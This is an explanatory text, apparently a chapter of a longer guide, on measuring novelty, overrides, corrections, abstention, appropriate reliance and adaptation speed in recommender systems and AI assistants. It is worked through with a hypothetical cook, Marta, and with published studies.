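Ignoring novelties in the first few months reduces the error, but slowly. With 50 equally likely favourites, about 16% of them would still be missing from the log after 90 dinners. When she joins, Marta could also tick the dishes she already knows. Alternatively, a dish could count as new in any period if she hasn't cooked it in her previous 90 dinners. The expected rate for the random cook is then 16% in every window, so the curve is flat and periods are easier to compare. However, a revived old dish also counts as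 new, so this version measures how often she cooks something she hasn't cooked recently.

Accidental clicks inflate novelty more than most other measures, because a stray tap in a large catalogue usually lands on something the person has never opened. Suppose someone makes 200 clicks, four of them by accident, and ten of the deliberate clicks are on new items. If the accidental clicks are all on new items too, they raise the novelty rate from about 5% to 7%. The analyst can require a minimum time on the page, but this also removes items that the person opened out of curiosity and quickly rejected, which is real exploration. It's best to report the rate with and without the threshold.

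Old items with new labels can also be miscounted as new. A shop may give the same lentils a new product code, or an app may list "chickpea curry" and "chana masala" as two dishes. This is likely to be worse with an assistant that writes its own recipes, since it can give the same stew a different title every week. Comparing ingredients catches many duplicates. For the rest, someone who doesn't know which period a dish comes from should decide whether it is new.

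### Self-initiated and suggested novelty

A system can raise the novelty rate while the person stops looking for new things unaided. Suppose Marta's dinners in two months, before and after she started using the assistant, look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All dinners | 20 | 20 |
| Self-initiated dinners | 20 | 5 |
| Novel dishes she found herself | 4 | 1 |
| Novel dishes the assistant suggested | 0 | 6 |
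| Total novelty rate | 20% | 35% |
| Self-initiated novelties per dinner | 20% | 5% |
| Self-initiated novelties per self-initiated dinner | 20% | 20% |

The total has risen by three quarters, while the number of dishes she found herself has fallen by three quarters. The last row shows that she is as adventurous as before when she chooses unaided, but she chooses unaided less often. If she had still begun 20 dinners herself and found only one new dish, the last row would have fallen to 5%, which would suggest a loss of curiosity or skill. An analyst needs both denominators to tell these cases apart.

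Anderson and colleagues divided Spotify listening into organic and programmed streams, which would allow this kind of separate count for music. But the listening history has to cover both kinds of stream, because a song that someone first heard in a personalised playlist is no longer new when she searches for it.

Suggestions also leave fewer new things for the person to find herself. If Marta knows 10 of 50 equally likely dishes, an unaided random choice has an 80% chance of being new to her. After the assistant introduces her to 20 more, the chance is only 40%. Some of a fall in self-initiated novelty can therefore come from the assistant showing her new dishes, rather than from a loss of initiative.

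Being shown unfamiliar items is different from choosing them. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender that can reserve two thirds of a list for kinds of film the user has rarely watched. With lists of ten films and viewing histories of 50, this lowered the average similarity of films within a list from 0.34 to 0.26. A language model then stood in for 300 users and picked between lists with and without the exploratory films. It picked the exploratory list 73% of the time with lists of five and histories of 50, but only 38% of the time with lists of ten and histories of ten. No person chose a film in the study, so the results leave open whether people would watch the unfamiliar films or look for others like them.

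Published figures on self-initiated novelty may be hard to find. Pappalardo and colleagues sorted research on recommenders into nine outcomes. These include diversity and volume, but none is specific to novel or self-initiated actions.

### Exploration is more than variety

Novelty is a better sign of exploration than the effective number or how often someone switches, but an imperfect one. Someone who alternates between two favourite dishes has an effective number of 2 and changes dish every evening, but she isn't exploring, because she already knows what both taste like. If the shop has run out of lentils and Marta buys the only other tin on the shelf, she will have a novel dinner without having looked for one. She can also explore without novelty, by going back to a restaurant that has changed its cook.

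Psychologists distinguish two forms of exploration. In directed exploration, a person favours an option because she knows little about it and wants the information. In random exploration, her choices become noisier, so she sometimes takes an option other than the one that looks best. A simple model gives each option the score

value + b × uncertainty + noise,

and assumes that she takes the option with the highest score. Directed exploration means a larger b, and random exploration means more noise. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* explains that noise can lift an option above a better one, and that choosing this way is surprisingly effective if the chooser adds the right amount.

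An ordinary log can't easily separate choosing something new to learn about it from choosing carelessly. People mostly choose what they like, so they know most about the things they like. When Marta picks an unfamiliar dish, it is often also one she expects to enjoy less, so either explanation could fit. A recommender that mainly shows her the highest-scoring dishes probably makes the two harder to separate, because it gives her few chances to learn about the rest.

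### The Horizon Task

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) addressed this problem with an experiment called the Horizon Task. Participants play a series of short games, each with two slot machines that pay different amounts on average. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. In some games participants have to play one machine three times and the other once, and in the rest they play each machine twice. Each game then allows either one or six free choices.

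The analysis focuses on the first free choice. The experimenter dictated the earlier plays, so what the participant knows about each machine doesn't depend on which one she prefers. In one-choice games, she can't use anything she learns from her choice. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out, these games therefore provide a baseline for how much she likes or avoids the unknown and how erratically she chooses. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* defines directed and random exploration as increases from that baseline to the six-choice games. Directed exploration is the increase in how often people pick the machine they have seen only once. Random exploration is the increase in how often they pick the machine with the lower average when they have seen both twice.

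Wilson and colleagues found that participants sought more information and made noisier decisions when they had six choices ahead of them. People thus seem to explore in both ways, and to do so more when they can use what they learn. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reports a similar pattern in a related experiment, where participants chose less-known and lower-value options more often when they had more choices to come.

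The Horizon Task is much less reliable as a test of how exploratory a particular person is. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 175 people the Horizon Task and two similar tasks twice, six weeks apart. The reliability of directed exploration in the Horizon Task was 0.30, where 1 means that people's scores kept the same relative positions. For the measure closest to random exploration, it was about 0.11. Directed exploration in the Horizon Task also correlated at only 0.12 and 0.17 with directed exploration in the other two tasks. How often people switched machines was more reliable (between 0.56 and 0.69), but someone who alternated between two favourites would get the highest possible switching score.

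The group results were mixed too. Directed exploration increased in both sessions, but noise increased only in the first. In the long games alone, participants hardly favoured the less-known machine. They avoided it in the short games and avoided it less in the long ones, which is a weaker result than active information seeking. Some of this may be due to changes in the task. Witte and colleagues used 80 games instead of 160 and didn't display earlier payouts, so participants had to remember them. The payouts were also set so that trying the less-known machine never changed which machine looked better, so exploring brought no benefit.

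There may be no general tendency to explore for such tasks to measure. According to Witte and colleagues, *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* looked for one across a wider range of tasks and found no converging evidence of it. In Witte and colleagues' own data, how much people explored in the tasks did not correlate significantly with how exploratory they said they were. An analyst therefore shouldn't use someone's Horizon Task score as evidence that an assistant has made that person less curious. The task is better suited to experiments that compare the averages of large groups.

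The same idea applies to ordinary logs. If Marta explores to learn, she should try more unfamiliar restaurants in her first month in a new city than in her last, when she has little time left to return to the good ones. If she tries equally many in both months, she may be varying her choices for some other reason.

### Does a push towards the unfamiliar last?

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, followed people for six weeks as they explored an unfamiliar kind of music. Each participant picked one of 13 genres from a list that put those furthest from her current taste first. The researchers then randomly gave her one of two playlists from that genre. One had a personalisation setting of 0.8 out of 1 and mainly contained songs close to her existing taste, while the other had a setting of 0.2 and mainly contained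 songs typical of the genre. In three later sessions, she could use a slider to choose the setting for her next playlist.

After a week with the first playlist, people who had started with the typical songs set the slider about 0.08 lower than the others. The starting settings had differed by 0.6, so only about an eighth of the difference remained. In later sessions, the starting playlist no longer had a clear effect on the slider. People tried various positions and on average ended up near 0.6. Data from only the first two sessions would have shown that the nudge worked, but not how quickly its effect faded.

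Engagement also declined. The share of participants who said they had played their playlist at least twice fell from 86% for the first playlist to 55% for the third. The share who used it to find other artists or songs in the genre went from 32% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the playlist this way seems close to self-initiated novelty, but participants most often found new music through Spotify's recommendations based on the playlist. These figures may also overstate engagement, since they rely on memory and Liang and Willemsen didn't invite some of the least engaged participants to the last two sessions.

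Over the six weeks, participants' most-played songs on Spotify moved slightly closer to the genre they had chosen, especially among those who had started with the typical songs. The nudge may therefore have had a small lasting effect on listening even though its effect on the slider faded. The overall movement is weaker evidence because every participant used the tool, and Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they can't tell whether the tool caused it. The movement also doesn't show that people played anything new in the genre. The measure compares averages of four audio features, including energy and acousticness, so a pop fan who switched to quieter, more acoustic pop could register as moving towards classical music.

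## Reading overrides, corrections and abstention

Diversity scores and novelty counts measure what a person did, but not whether she turned the system down. A fall in Marta's variety has a different meaning if she still rejects recipes that don't suit her than if she has stopped looking at them. A person makes an override when she rejects, replaces or stops a particular suggestion or action. She makes a correction when she tells the system to change its profile or its future behaviour. Abstention means that she takes none of the options offered, or that the system declines to suggest or act.

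### Choosing the denominator

By her second year, Marta's assistant proposes one dinner each evening and orders the ingredients unless she objects. Over 50 evenings she rejects four proposals and edits six, for example by swapping rice for potatoes. She stops one order while the assistant is placing it and sends three deliveries back. She fixes one of three wrong entries in her profile.

| Event | Count | Out of | Rate |
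|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | 4 | 50 dinners proposed | 8% |
| Editing | 6 | 50 dinners proposed | 12% |
| Stopping an action | 1 | 46 orders begun | 2% |
| Undoing it later | 3 | 45 orders completed | 7% |
| Changing the profile | 1 | 3 wrong entries | 33% |

The denominators differ because Marta can stop an order only after the assistant has begun it, and return one only after it has arrived. If no dinner appears in more than one row, she overrode 14 of the 50 proposals, or 28%. A company that counts only outright rejections would report 8% for the same behaviour, so an override rate means little without a list of the events it counts.

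Measuring edits requires a written rule for which changes count as overrides, since replacing rice with potatoes is a small change but replacing fish with lentils makes a different dinner. Measuring how often users undo a choice they accepted requires a fixed follow-up period, and the log often misses these cases. If Marta accepts an order of fish and then lets it go off in the fridge, the log still shows an accepted order.

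Lists need separate treatment. When the assistant shows six recipes and Marta picks two, she hasn't overridden the other four. Counting them as overrides would give an override rate of 67% even if she liked all six. With a list, only an explicit dismissal or a refusal of everything on it is good evidence that she objected.

The log should also show whether the profile changed after an override. "Not tonight" is an override and "never again" is a correction, but an app with a single reject button records both the same way. If it treats every rejected curry as evidence that Marta dislikes curry, turning one down because she was tired may change what she sees for months.

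### What a low override rate can mean

Users can have a low override rate because the suggestions fit or because they trust the system. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Some of this correlation may arise because people who notice themselves agreeing with the system conclude that they must trust it.

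Fatigue is a third possibility. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it acts, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic suggests that reviewing them can become habitual, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case approving nearly all of them is correct. We can't tell from the 97% figure whether users approve out of habit or good judgement, and Anthropic was using it to argue for fewer prompts. Reply times would help distinguish the two. If Marta spends eight seconds on the first suggestion of an evening and one second on the twentieth, and lets more bad ones through towards the end, she is probably tired.

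Overriding may also be too much work. If Marta has to open four menus to cancel an order, she may put up with a dinner she doesn't want. The developer can test this by replacing the menus with a single button and seeing whether overrides rise. Finally, she may have lost the judgement she needs to object. The developer can get some evidence of this by asking her to plan a week of dinners without the assistant and comparing the plan with ones she made before she had it.

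A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from an alert user, a bad system, or a system designed to broaden what someone does. Unfamiliar dishes will suit Marta less often than her favourites, so she will reject them more often. A company that sets out to minimise overrides therefore has a reason to stop offering anything new.

### The same rate from two different people

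Nadia and Owen each receive 200 suggestions, of which ten fit them badly, and each overrides ten.

| | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Overall override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Bad suggestions overridden | 9 of 10 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Good suggestions overridden | 1 of 190 (0.5%) | 8 of 190 (4%) |
| Bad suggestions accepted | 1 | 8 |

Only Nadia can clearly tell good suggestions from bad ones. Someone who picked ten of the 200 suggestions at random would catch two or more of the bad ones about 8% of the time, so Owen's two catches are weak evidence that he can tell them apart. His mistakes also affect his profile, because the system records eight bad suggestions as things he likes and may record eight good ones as things he doesn't.

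Ten bad suggestions are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for Owen's 20% runs from about 3% to 56%, and the one for Nadia's 90% from about 55% to nearly 100%. The data show that the two differ, but not by how much.

The comparison assumes we know which ten suggestions were bad. Nobody knows this for a real log, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring overrides.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

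Researchers who study AI advice usually avoid the problem by setting tasks with known answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. If the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They therefore use only the cases where exactly one of the two was right, and calculate two ratios:

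- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of times the person switched to correct advice, divided by the number of times her first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of times she kept a correct answer, divided by the number of times her first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Without a record of the person's answer before she saw the advice, an analyst can calculate only how often her final answer matches the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction and distinguishes it from the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed her answer to match the system's. Someone who already agreed with the system in 95% of cases and never changed her answer has an agreement fraction of 95% and a switch fraction of zero.

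Schemmer and colleagues gave 200 people 16 hotel reviews each and asked which were fake. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation had an RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. This means that they gave up a wrong answer for correct advice 29.6% of the time, and a correct answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They were almost equally likely to switch whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that they had little ability to tell the difference. Schemmer and colleagues, however, read the high RSR as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice.

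Adding the two ratios and subtracting one makes this easy to check. The result is one for a person who always responds correctly, and zero for a person who never switches, always switches or switches at random. For these participants it is about 0.015. In another group, which also saw the words that had influenced the AI most, RAIR was 38.9% and RSR was 69.5%, which gives about 0.08. Both results are low, perhaps because the task was hard. Before seeing any advice, participants classified only about 55% of the reviews correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

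Changes that improve one ratio can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than without examples. A higher overall score can mislead for a similar reason. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

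Researchers have not settled on a single measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the studies used a multi-step procedure like the one with the hotel reviews, so researchers agree more on how to collect the data than on how to score them. Nearly all the participants were novices at the task, whereas Marta knows her own taste in food better than anyone.

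### When no answer is correct

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. The same is true of what Marta should have for dinner, but an analyst can still record her choice before the suggestion appears and use her own later judgement in place of a correct answer.

For 100 evenings, Marta writes down what she would cook before the assistant makes its proposal. The two agree on 60 evenings and differ on 40. On those 40 she switches to the proposal 24 times and keeps her own idea 16 times. The next day she says whether she would choose the same way again:

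| | Would do the same again | Regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the suggestion | 18 | 6 |
| Kept her own choice | 12 | 4 |

If regret means that the other dish would have been better, the suggestion was better on 22 evenings (18 + 4), and Marta took it on 18 of them, or 82%. Her own idea was better on 18 evenings (12 + 6), and she kept it on 12, or 67%. These percentages are the equivalents of RAIR and RSR. They are less certain than the originals because Marta never ate the other dish and may defend whatever she chose. She could compare the two dishes if she sometimes cooked the rejected one later in the week.

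The same record contains Marta's first and final choices for the same 100 evenings, so the analyst can check directly for narrowing by comparing their effective numbers, without adjusting for unequal records. If the effective number is nine for her first choices and six for her final choices, switching to the assistant's proposals is making her dinners less varied. The override rate alone cannot show this, because 24 switches could make her dinners either more or less varied.

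The comparison can miss slower effects, because after two years the assistant may have shaped Marta's first choices too. If her first choices matched its proposals on 60 evenings out of 100 last year and on 85 this year, its profile of her may have improved, or she may have learned to think of what it usually suggests. If her first choices also became less varied, that would be a reason to suspect that she had learned from its suggestions.

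Asking Marta for her first choice can also change her final one, because she may think harder about dinner than usual or stick to what she wrote down. To test for this, the analyst can ask on a randomly chosen tenth of evenings and check whether she overrides the assistant more often on those evenings than on the others. If an agent ordered the food by itself, she would have to write her list before seeing what it had bought.

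A simpler method uses rules that the person sets in advance. If Marta has said she won't cook anything that takes longer than 45 minutes on a weekday, a two-hour stew on a Tuesday is a bad suggestion by her own standard. Marta doesn't have to answer questions each evening, but the method misses any suggestion that follows her rules and still doesn't suit her.

### Planting bad suggestions

Good systems make few mistakes, which slows the measurement down. At the rate in Nadia's example, an analyst who wants 40 bad suggestions has to wait for 800 suggestions in total, or more than two years of dinners. Analysts may be tempted to plant bad suggestions to shorten the wait.

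Similarly, Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that classified 86% of reviews correctly, but selected the reviews so that half the advice participants saw was wrong. They told participants roughly how the AI worked but not how accurate it was. The stakes were small, since each correct answer earned 12 cents and following all eight pieces of wrong advice would cost a participant less than a euro.

A planted suggestion in someone's real meal plan can do more harm. It may waste her money and her evening, and an ingredient she is allergic to could put her in hospital. If she accepts the suggestion, it may also enter her profile and affect later ones. The company running the test is also exploiting the trust it is trying to measure, and she didn't agree to any of this by installing a recipe app.

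Some of these problems have practical solutions. The researcher can ask for consent in advance, explaining that a few suggestions over the coming months will be deliberately poor without saying which. Planted suggestions should be cheap and easy to reverse, and should never involve health or large sums of money. The system should keep them out of the person's profile and reveal each one before an order goes out. The person should be able to leave the test at any time. But the warning will probably make people more careful, so the results may overstate how well they detect bad suggestions in everyday use.

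The researcher can often avoid planting poor suggestions in live use. One option is to show Marta a mixture of old and deliberately poor suggestions in a separate session where nothing gets ordered. Another is to have her rate a random sample of last month's suggestions without seeing which ones she accepted. Rating past suggestions takes longer to produce enough bad examples, but they are the system's real mistakes, which may be harder to spot than invented ones.

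### Overrides among experienced users of a coding agent

The largest published dataset on people stopping an agent comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

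The interruption data make it less likely that people stop paying attention as they get used to the agent, which the approval data alone might suggest. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate doesn't count refusals at the prompt, so the increase from 5% to 9% doesn't show that experienced users override the agent more often overall.

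The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption, so either description is defensible.

Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a setting to suit themselves. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, so a new study would start from a different baseline. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been less cautious than average from the start.

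Many interruptions were not rejections either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying conversations because of privacy restrictions.

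A second measure can help explain a low override rate. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better performance is a more plausible explanation for the fall than fatigue, because fatigue would not be expected to raise the success rate.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a coding agent, didn't test for narrowing. It didn't measure whether people built a smaller range of programs or considered fewer ways of building them. Code is also unusually easy to check, because a user can run it and see whether it works, whereas Marta has no similar way to find out what she missed over a year of dinners.

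### Corrections depend on what people can see

A single correction may have more effect than a hundred overrides, because it can change many later suggestions while an override affects only one. It may also take time to work, as the next section discusses. To judge how well someone corrects a system, the analyst needs to know how many errors the profile contains and how many of them the person has seen.

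Marta's profile has 30 entries, of which three are wrong. She looks at ten entries, finds one of the wrong ones and fixes it. She has corrected 3% of all entries, 33% of the wrong ones, and 100% of the wrong ones she saw. The 3% figure makes her look passive, but she left the other two errors uncorrected because they were among the 20 entries she didn't look at.

People can correct only what they know the system has stored, and it often stores things they didn't ask it to. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 users, 65 of whom had at least one entry. They searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory", and found that only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request.

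Keyword searches can miss requests that are worded differently and count phrases that aren't requests. However, a larger study with a broader search found nearly the same share. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. They searched in several languages, allowed for spelling mistakes, and found an explicit command before 4.64% of updates.

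An entry that nobody requested may still be accurate. When Dash and colleagues had a language model compare the entries with users' full histories, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The model didn't have access to files users had uploaded, so it may have marked some accurate entries as unsupported. The 65 users had about 32 entries each on average, which would mean about three weakly supported or unsupported entries per person. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like Nirvana, but may have been looking for a present for a friend.

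Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that ChatGPT didn't always display a notice when it saved a memory. Both studies also concern an older system. In 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a replacement that builds up its memory of a user in the background. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can now read and update a summary of ChatGPT's memory of them, see which information it used to personalise an answer, and edit or delete that information. These controls should make corrections easier. However, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not include everything in ChatGPT's memory. An outside analyst can therefore calculate a correction rate only for the part of the profile that the user can see.

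It is a useful warning sign when a user often overrides the same kind of suggestion but rarely corrects the system. If Marta rejects cassoulet on five Sundays in a row and never tells the assistant to stop suggesting it, she probably doesn't know how to, or has tried and failed. The direction of each correction also matters, because "no more Italian food" narrows what she will see, by her own choice, while "show me things I haven't tried" broadens it.

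### Abstention by the person

The user abstention rate is the number of times the person took none of the options, divided by the number of times the system offered some. In the year when Marta's assistant still sent her six recipes every Sunday, she accepted none on 13 of 52 Sundays, or 25%. On three of those 13, she was on holiday and never opened the list. Leaving them out gives 10 of 49, or 20%.

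Abstention shows that nothing on the list was good enough at that moment, but not what the person did instead. In eight of the ten weeks Marta cooked from her grandmother's notebook, and in the other two she ate takeaways. The notebook weeks are evidence that she still has options outside the app and can use them. An app that doesn't record dinners she plans herself would treat all ten weeks the same.

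If her abstention rate then drops to 2%, the lists may have improved, or she may have lost the notebook or the habit of opening it. Counting the dinners she initiates herself in the weeks when she accepts something would help to tell these explanations apart.

Some designs make abstention impossible to see. A video service that automatically plays the next episode records a viewing even if the person has fallen asleep. An agent that orders dinner whenever Marta doesn't reply treats her abstention as acceptance.

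### Abstention by the system

The system's abstention rate is the share of occasions when it could have suggested something or acted but declined to, including when it stopped to ask the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Offering a choice can widen the option set, because the user sees alternatives that the agent would otherwise have decided between alone. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

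A system can also lower its override rate by abstaining more often, without learning anything more about the user. Suppose Marta overrides ten of an assistant's 200 suggestions, a rate of 5%. The developer then sets the assistant to make suggestions only when it is confident, so it makes 150 and she overrides two. The rate falls to 1.3%, but the 50 missing suggestions may have included most of the unfamiliar dishes, since the assistant is least sure about those. Override rates should therefore appear next to the system's abstention rate, and a log should record the suggestions it considered but withheld.

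The evenings when the assistant makes no suggestion give some evidence of what Marta does unaided, but they aren't typical. The assistant may make none because she has guests or is in a new city, and she might cook something unusual then whether or not she had an assistant. Periods without suggestions are much more informative when the analyst chooses them at random.

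## Measuring adaptation speed after a change

Suppose Marta decides in March to eat much more fish. The assistant may take weeks to learn about this, and she may take weeks to start cooking differently. Adaptation speed therefore needs two measures, one of how soon the system's suggestions fit the user after the change and one of how soon the user's own actions change.

A slow system can narrow what Marta cooks without lowering her diversity score, for example by continuing to suggest beans until June. If the suggestions adapt within a week but her dinners don't change, the reason is more likely to be habit or the price of fish. A fast system can also narrow her cooking if it learns about the fish within days and then suggests only salmon.

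The system can't react until the person gives some sign of the change. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tested a tutoring system on lessons in which the student's preferred teaching style switched partway through. The system could react only after a student's reply reflected the new preference, and satisfaction recovered in the next turn. In everyday use, the first sign may come much later. If Marta thinks about fish for two weeks before she searches for a recipe, the assistant isn't responsible for that delay. An analyst should report how long the system took to adapt, measured both from the change and from its first sign in the log.

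### From a date to a half-life

The analyst first has to date the change, ideally using evidence from outside the system's log, such as a diagnosis, a house move or Marta's answer to a monthly question about what she wants to eat. If the analyst infers the date from the dinners Marta plans herself, the analyst can't use the same dinners to measure how long she took to adapt.

An event alone is weak evidence that a person's preferences have changed much. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences such as food and daily rhythms. Participants named a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences that it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Because the surveys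 were two weeks apart, they can't show whether a change took one day or ten.

Next, the analyst needs to measure how closely the assistant's suggestions match the new preference. If Marta now wants fish at 60% of her dinners and the assistant suggests it for 20%, the gap is 40 percentage points. She should restate her target every few weeks, because the gap can also close if she gives up on fish and comes to want what the assistant suggests.

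The analyst then tracks the gap over time, because a before-and-after comparison doesn't show how quickly it changes. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (2026) reports that a system's accuracy in deciding when to approach its users, measured by F1 score, rose by 28.41 points between the first three days and the second week. The daily curve shows that most of the rise came in the first four days. That experiment followed a system as it learned about new users, but the same kind of curve would work after a change.

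Two numbers summarise the curve. The time to a set level is how long the gap takes to fall to, say, five points. The half-life is how long it takes to halve. If the gap starts at G₀ and has half-life h, then after time t it is

G(t) = G₀ × 2^(−t/h).

The half-life is a fair summary only if each halving of the gap takes about as long as the one before. If the gap falls quickly to 15 points and stays there, the analyst should report the level where it stopped.

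Leaving out users who never reach the set level makes a system look faster than it is. Suppose the suggestions reach the level for six of ten users, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 weeks, and haven't reached it for the other four by week 12. The average for the six is 3.8 weeks, but the median for all ten is 5.5 weeks. If some users stop using the system in week five before reaching the level, the analyst knows only that they would have needed longer. Survival analysis, the standard method for times to an event, can use that information without assuming that these users reached the level or never would have.

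### A worked example

In Marta's case, the gap between what she wants and what the assistant suggests starts at 40 points and halves every three weeks. The gap between what she wants and the dinners she chooses without the assistant also starts at 40 points but halves every week.

| Weeks since the change | Gap in the assistant's suggestions | Gap in choices outside the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
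| 1 | 32 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.1 |

The assistant takes nine weeks to come within five points, and Marta takes three. Each total shortfall is the area under its curve, G₀ × h / ln 2. With one suggestion an evening, the assistant will propose about 12 fewer fish dinners than Marta wants over the whole transition. If all her dinners followed the faster curve, the shortfall would be about four dinners.

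The difference suggests that Marta can change faster than the assistant adapts, and that its suggestions may be slowing change in the dinners she cooks with it. But the two sets of dinners may differ in other ways. She may choose dinners without the assistant mainly at weekends, when the fish market is open, and use it on weekdays for quick meals that she never meant to change. The assistant also influences the dinners she chooses without it if it stocks the kitchen. The analyst needs a comparison condition, covered in the next section, to find out how fast her weekday dinners would have changed without the assistant.

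A real log would also be much noisier than the table. When half of the suggestions are fish, the share in a week of seven suggestions varies by about 19 points by chance, so one person's weekly figures are too noisy to distinguish a gap of ten from a gap of five. Averaging over 100 people who made a similar change would cut this variation to about two points.

### Stale profiles

A profile is stale when it contains something that is no longer true of the person. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes a software engineer, Brian Del Rosario, who had told a chatbot that he had a wife and three children. After the couple separated, he had to tell the chatbot about the separation so that it would leave her out of a trip it was planning. It then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a bad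 day at work.

Only the first part of this is staleness. Once he had mentioned the separation, the profile was up to date, but the chatbot applied the new fact where it didn't belong. Similarly, he had said he wanted to lose weight, and the chatbot brought this up when he asked about restaurants on holiday, though the goal may still have held at home. In the article's clearest example of staleness, which is hypothetical, someone tells a chatbot that she is training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and never mentions it, so six months later the meal plans still suit a runner.

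An analyst should therefore count outdated and misplaced uses of the profile separately, because faster updating would fix only the outdated ones. *OP-Bench* (2026) suggests why misplaced uses are common. The memory systems it tested retrieved stored facts even when they were irrelevant, and the language models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that storing memories in files helped assistants select the right preference but led them to apply preferences in the wrong contexts. *HabitusMem* (2026) proposes a memory that records how credible each preference is, where it applies, and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it.

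### Benchmarks of changing preferences

Researchers have built many tests of whether language models keep up with a changing user. An early one, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), includes questions on whether a model remembers the whole sequence of a user's preference changes. *EvoArena* (2026) updates a preference one to five times in succession, and *AlpsBench* (2026), which draws on real dialogues, lists preference drift among the things models handle badly.

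*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without contradicting it, as when a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Models are tested with three kinds of question: a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and a request for a commute plan. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini answered 92% of the direct questions correctly, but it resisted the false assumption only 30% of the time and used the new information unprompted 71% of the time.

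Chao and colleagues' prototype, which decides whether old memories still hold whenever new information arrives, scored 68.0%. Its lead comes from the first two kinds of question, especially from resisting false assumptions. On the third kind, which is closest to everyday use, it scored 32% and 43% on the two types of scenario, while Gemini scored 71% and 55%.

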